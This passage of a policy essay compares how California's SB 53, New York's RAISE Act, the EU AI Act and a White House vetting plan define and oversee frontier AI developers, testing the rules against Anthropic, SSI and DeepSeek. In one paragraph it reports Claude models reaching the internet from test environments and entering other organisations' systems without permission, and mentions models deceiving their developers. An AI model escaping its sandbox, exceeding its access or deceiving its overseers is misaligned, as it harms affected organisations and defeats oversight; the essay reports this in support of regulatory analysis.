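Under the law, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty. But the company writes the framework and may weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer can therefore keep a conditional promise like OpenAI's, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones.

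The most relevant duty for live players is probably the one on in-house use, because a developer could come close to transformative AI with a model it has never released, and most safety rules apply only at release. The summaries go in confidence to California's Office of Emergency Services, so at least someone outside the company will see them, though the public won't.

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly. An incident generally has to involve death, injury or more than $1 billion of damage, though the law also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Such cases probably don't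 count under SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) list better information on serious incidents among the things California still needs.

The penalties are also small. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A company of that size would comply to protect its reputation or avoid provoking a tougher law.

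New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it won't apply until 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

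Hochul signed the act on condition that the legislature amend it to follow California's more closely. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. The amended act uses California's $500 million revenue test instead. A laboratory that spends heavily but has no revenue would have had full duties under the original version, but doesn't under the amended one.

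Congress could override both states' laws. In June 2026 the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily block certain state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses "systemic risk", regardless of its maker's revenue. The maker must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

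The Act is also more flexible than the American laws. As Bommasani and colleagues explain, the Commission can designate a model below the line based on its size, test results or reach (10,000 registered business users is one criterion). A scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the numerical criteria don't cover. The developer of a model above the line can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

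Most leading developers plan to comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which spells out the Act's general duties. The code asks for a safety framework and sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. It also requires independent outside evaluations if the developer can find qualified assessors, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in summer 2025, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to the same paper. They still have to obey the Act, but must show their compliance another way.

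### The White House's vetting plan

The federal government has tried to examine leading models without passing a law. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) attributes the review plan to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which could expose weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before release (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The National Security Agency runs the classified tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order disclaims any power to license models or approve them in advance (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

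Officials finished the detailed framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies that month. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it would concentrate on the best American models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and exempt open-weight models. This comes closer than any state law to naming the live players. The exemption also leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw if tests later find a problem.

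The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord under which the companies agreed to monitor their models, have internal and external auditors check the controls, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. Mascellino lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The first five are the American live players, so the accord covered all of them and only one other company. It creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

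In mid-October a federal task force gave itself 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It plans a system for companies to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems early (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but it did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

Despite the word "voluntary," the government can still force developers to act. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government made Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. There was no published threshold, so no company could have worked out beforehand whether it was at risk.

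### Performance or spending instead of compute

Brundage and colleagues classify a general-purpose AI system as frontier AI if its performance across a wide range of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This threshold rises as models improve, and a developer can't avoid it by training efficiently.

The definition covers a narrower range of models when progress slows. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a model currently counts if it is within about 14 points of the leader. Kimi K3, which was five points behind in July, qualifies. If progress slowed to four points a year, a model would have to be within four points of the leader, and one like K3 would no longer qualify even though it was no less dangerous. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also note that a specialised model could be dangerous in one field and still do poorly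 on general tests. A performance test also can't easily trigger duties before training, because nobody knows a model's score until the model exists.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who both contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, have separately proposed regulating companies instead of models, with yearly spending on AI research and development as the trigger. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it guards its models and uses them in-house, which doesn't change when a training run crosses a threshold. A company knows its budget in advance, and accountants already know how to check spending. But companies have some freedom in what they label as research, and a developer that makes good use of a small budget would escape these rules.

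### Three developers under each rule

Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and DeepSeek are useful test cases because their strengths differ. Anthropic has compute, revenue and leading models. SSI has raised billions of dollars but has no product. DeepSeek trains good models cheaply and publishes them. The spending test in the last row uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year.

| Rule | Anthropic | SSI | DeepSeek |
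|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Full duties | A few duties and no state penalties, if it has started a large enough run | Escapes unless a model exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Full duties | Escapes the main duties | Probably escapes |
| EU AI Act | Full duties | Escapes until it releases a model in Europe | Caught above 10²⁵ FLOP, or if the Commission designates a model |
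| White House vetting | Covered, if it agrees | Unclear | Exempt |
| No more than a year behind | Caught | Escapes, having no public scores | Caught |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Caught | Probably caught | Unclear |

Anthropic is easy to classify even though it doesn't disclose its training compute. Epoch estimates that it had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s in December 2025. If each did 400 trillion useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days.

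SSI could also cross California's line. If, as supposed earlier, it had about 38,000 H100 equivalents before its deal with Nvidia, a training run using all of them would cross the line in eleven weeks. SSI would then be a frontier developer, but with no revenue it couldn't be a large one. Nvidia's investment doesn't change this because it doesn't make Nvidia an affiliate, which would have to control SSI or be under common control with it. SSI therefore wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or submit summaries of in-house risk, even though in-house risk is the only kind that a laboratory planning to release nothing before superintelligence will have for years. It wouldn't have to publish even the basic report until it made a model available to others. It would still have to report critical incidents and could not retaliate against employees who raised the alarm. But SB 53 provides no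 state penalty if SSI failed to report, so the state would largely depend on SSI's employees to raise the alarm.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Later DeepSeek models may well have crossed the EU's threshold. If so, publishing the weights wouldn't reduce DeepSeek's duties, because the Act's concessions for open models don't extend to those with systemic risk. The Commission could also designate a smaller model because of its reach, but "registered business users" is an awkward measure for a model that anyone can download without registering. The American states could cover Alibaba more easily, since its shopping business takes in far more than $500 million a year, but it too would need to have trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

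None of the six rules clearly covers all three developers. A rule that applied to companies passing either the performance test or the spending test would probably cover them all.

### Missing a contender or burdening a bystander

SSI and DeepSeek show how a law can miss a developer that matters, but a law can also miss a leading developer's models. If Epoch's speculative estimates are right, GPT-5 fell below California's compute threshold while the weaker Grok 4 was well above it. In that case, OpenAI would still be a frontier developer if any of its other models had qualified, but the duty to report on each new frontier model would not have applied to GPT-5. Kimi K2.5, which also outscored Grok 4, used too little compute to reach even the lower European threshold.

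The opposite error is to burden a company that isn't in contention. Thinking Machines Lab is not a live player, but the Act would presume that its Inkling model poses systemic risk because its training compute, about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just over the EU threshold. The company would have to meet the EU's duties or persuade the Commission that Inkling poses no such risk. Kimi K2.5 faces neither requirement unless the Commission designates it.

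Falling training costs make both errors more common. At $3 per chip-hour and the same 400 trillion operations a second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $21 million and one of 10²⁶ about $210 million. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, the larger run will cost about $100 million in two years, and more companies that are far behind the leading developers will be able to exceed the threshold. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a growing number of capable models will stay below it.

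Raising the threshold fixes only the first of these problems, and only temporarily. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶. But the training compute of leading models has doubled about every six months, and at that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes compute thresholds as meant to rise over time so that they affect only a few systems. He assumed that more compute would keep driving progress, and noted that his proposals would be much less convincing if developers found large efficiency gains.

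The right balance between the two errors depends on how much damage a missed developer could do. Suppose, for illustration, that complying costs a small laboratory $10 million a year. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion of damage. To justify its cost, the rule would have to lower the yearly chance of a disaster that size by one percentage point, which is a lot to expect from paperwork. For a $1 trillion disaster, a thousandth of a percentage point would be enough. Small laboratories that might build transformative AI should therefore have some duties, preferably cheap ones such as confidential reports. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable regulators could also quickly exempt companies that a threshold catches by mistake.

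### Whether the leaders benefit

Leaders can afford safety rules better than their challengers, so people often suspect that such rules protect the leaders' position. The same $10 million would be about 0.015% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 2% of the revenue of a company that had just passed $500 million. A challenger would notice that expense, though it is small next to the cost of chips. A threshold that exempts small companies also works against the leaders, since Anthropic has to publish and follow a framework while SSI doesn't.

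The White House's framework gives more reason for suspicion because it was secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the administration to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. The selected companies could prepare for the tests and comment on them, while smaller and open-source developers were mostly not included. The exemption for open models weakens this complaint, but a small company with a closed model could still be at a disadvantage. The 30-day review itself should hardly affect the race, because it delays sales but lets the developer keep using the model for its own research.

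The leading developers also hire people who helped design the rules. Ball is now at OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write *Trust but Verify*, is now at Anthropic. Another of the guide's writers has moved to the California office that receives SB 53's incident reports. Such moves are hard to avoid because few people understand both AI and regulation. They don't show that anyone acted improperly, but they are a good reason to publish the rules and let outsiders check who is covered.

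SB 53 probably protects the public more than it protects the leading developers. Its duties are light, its thresholds are public, and its heaviest requirements fall on the companies that can most easily pay for them. Its main weakness is that it treats revenue as a sign of importance. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The simplest improvement would be to count a frontier developer as large if either its revenue or its spending on AI research exceeded $500 million. That would cover a laboratory like SSI without burdening ordinary start-ups. It would do little about DeepSeek, because a state can't easily collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou.
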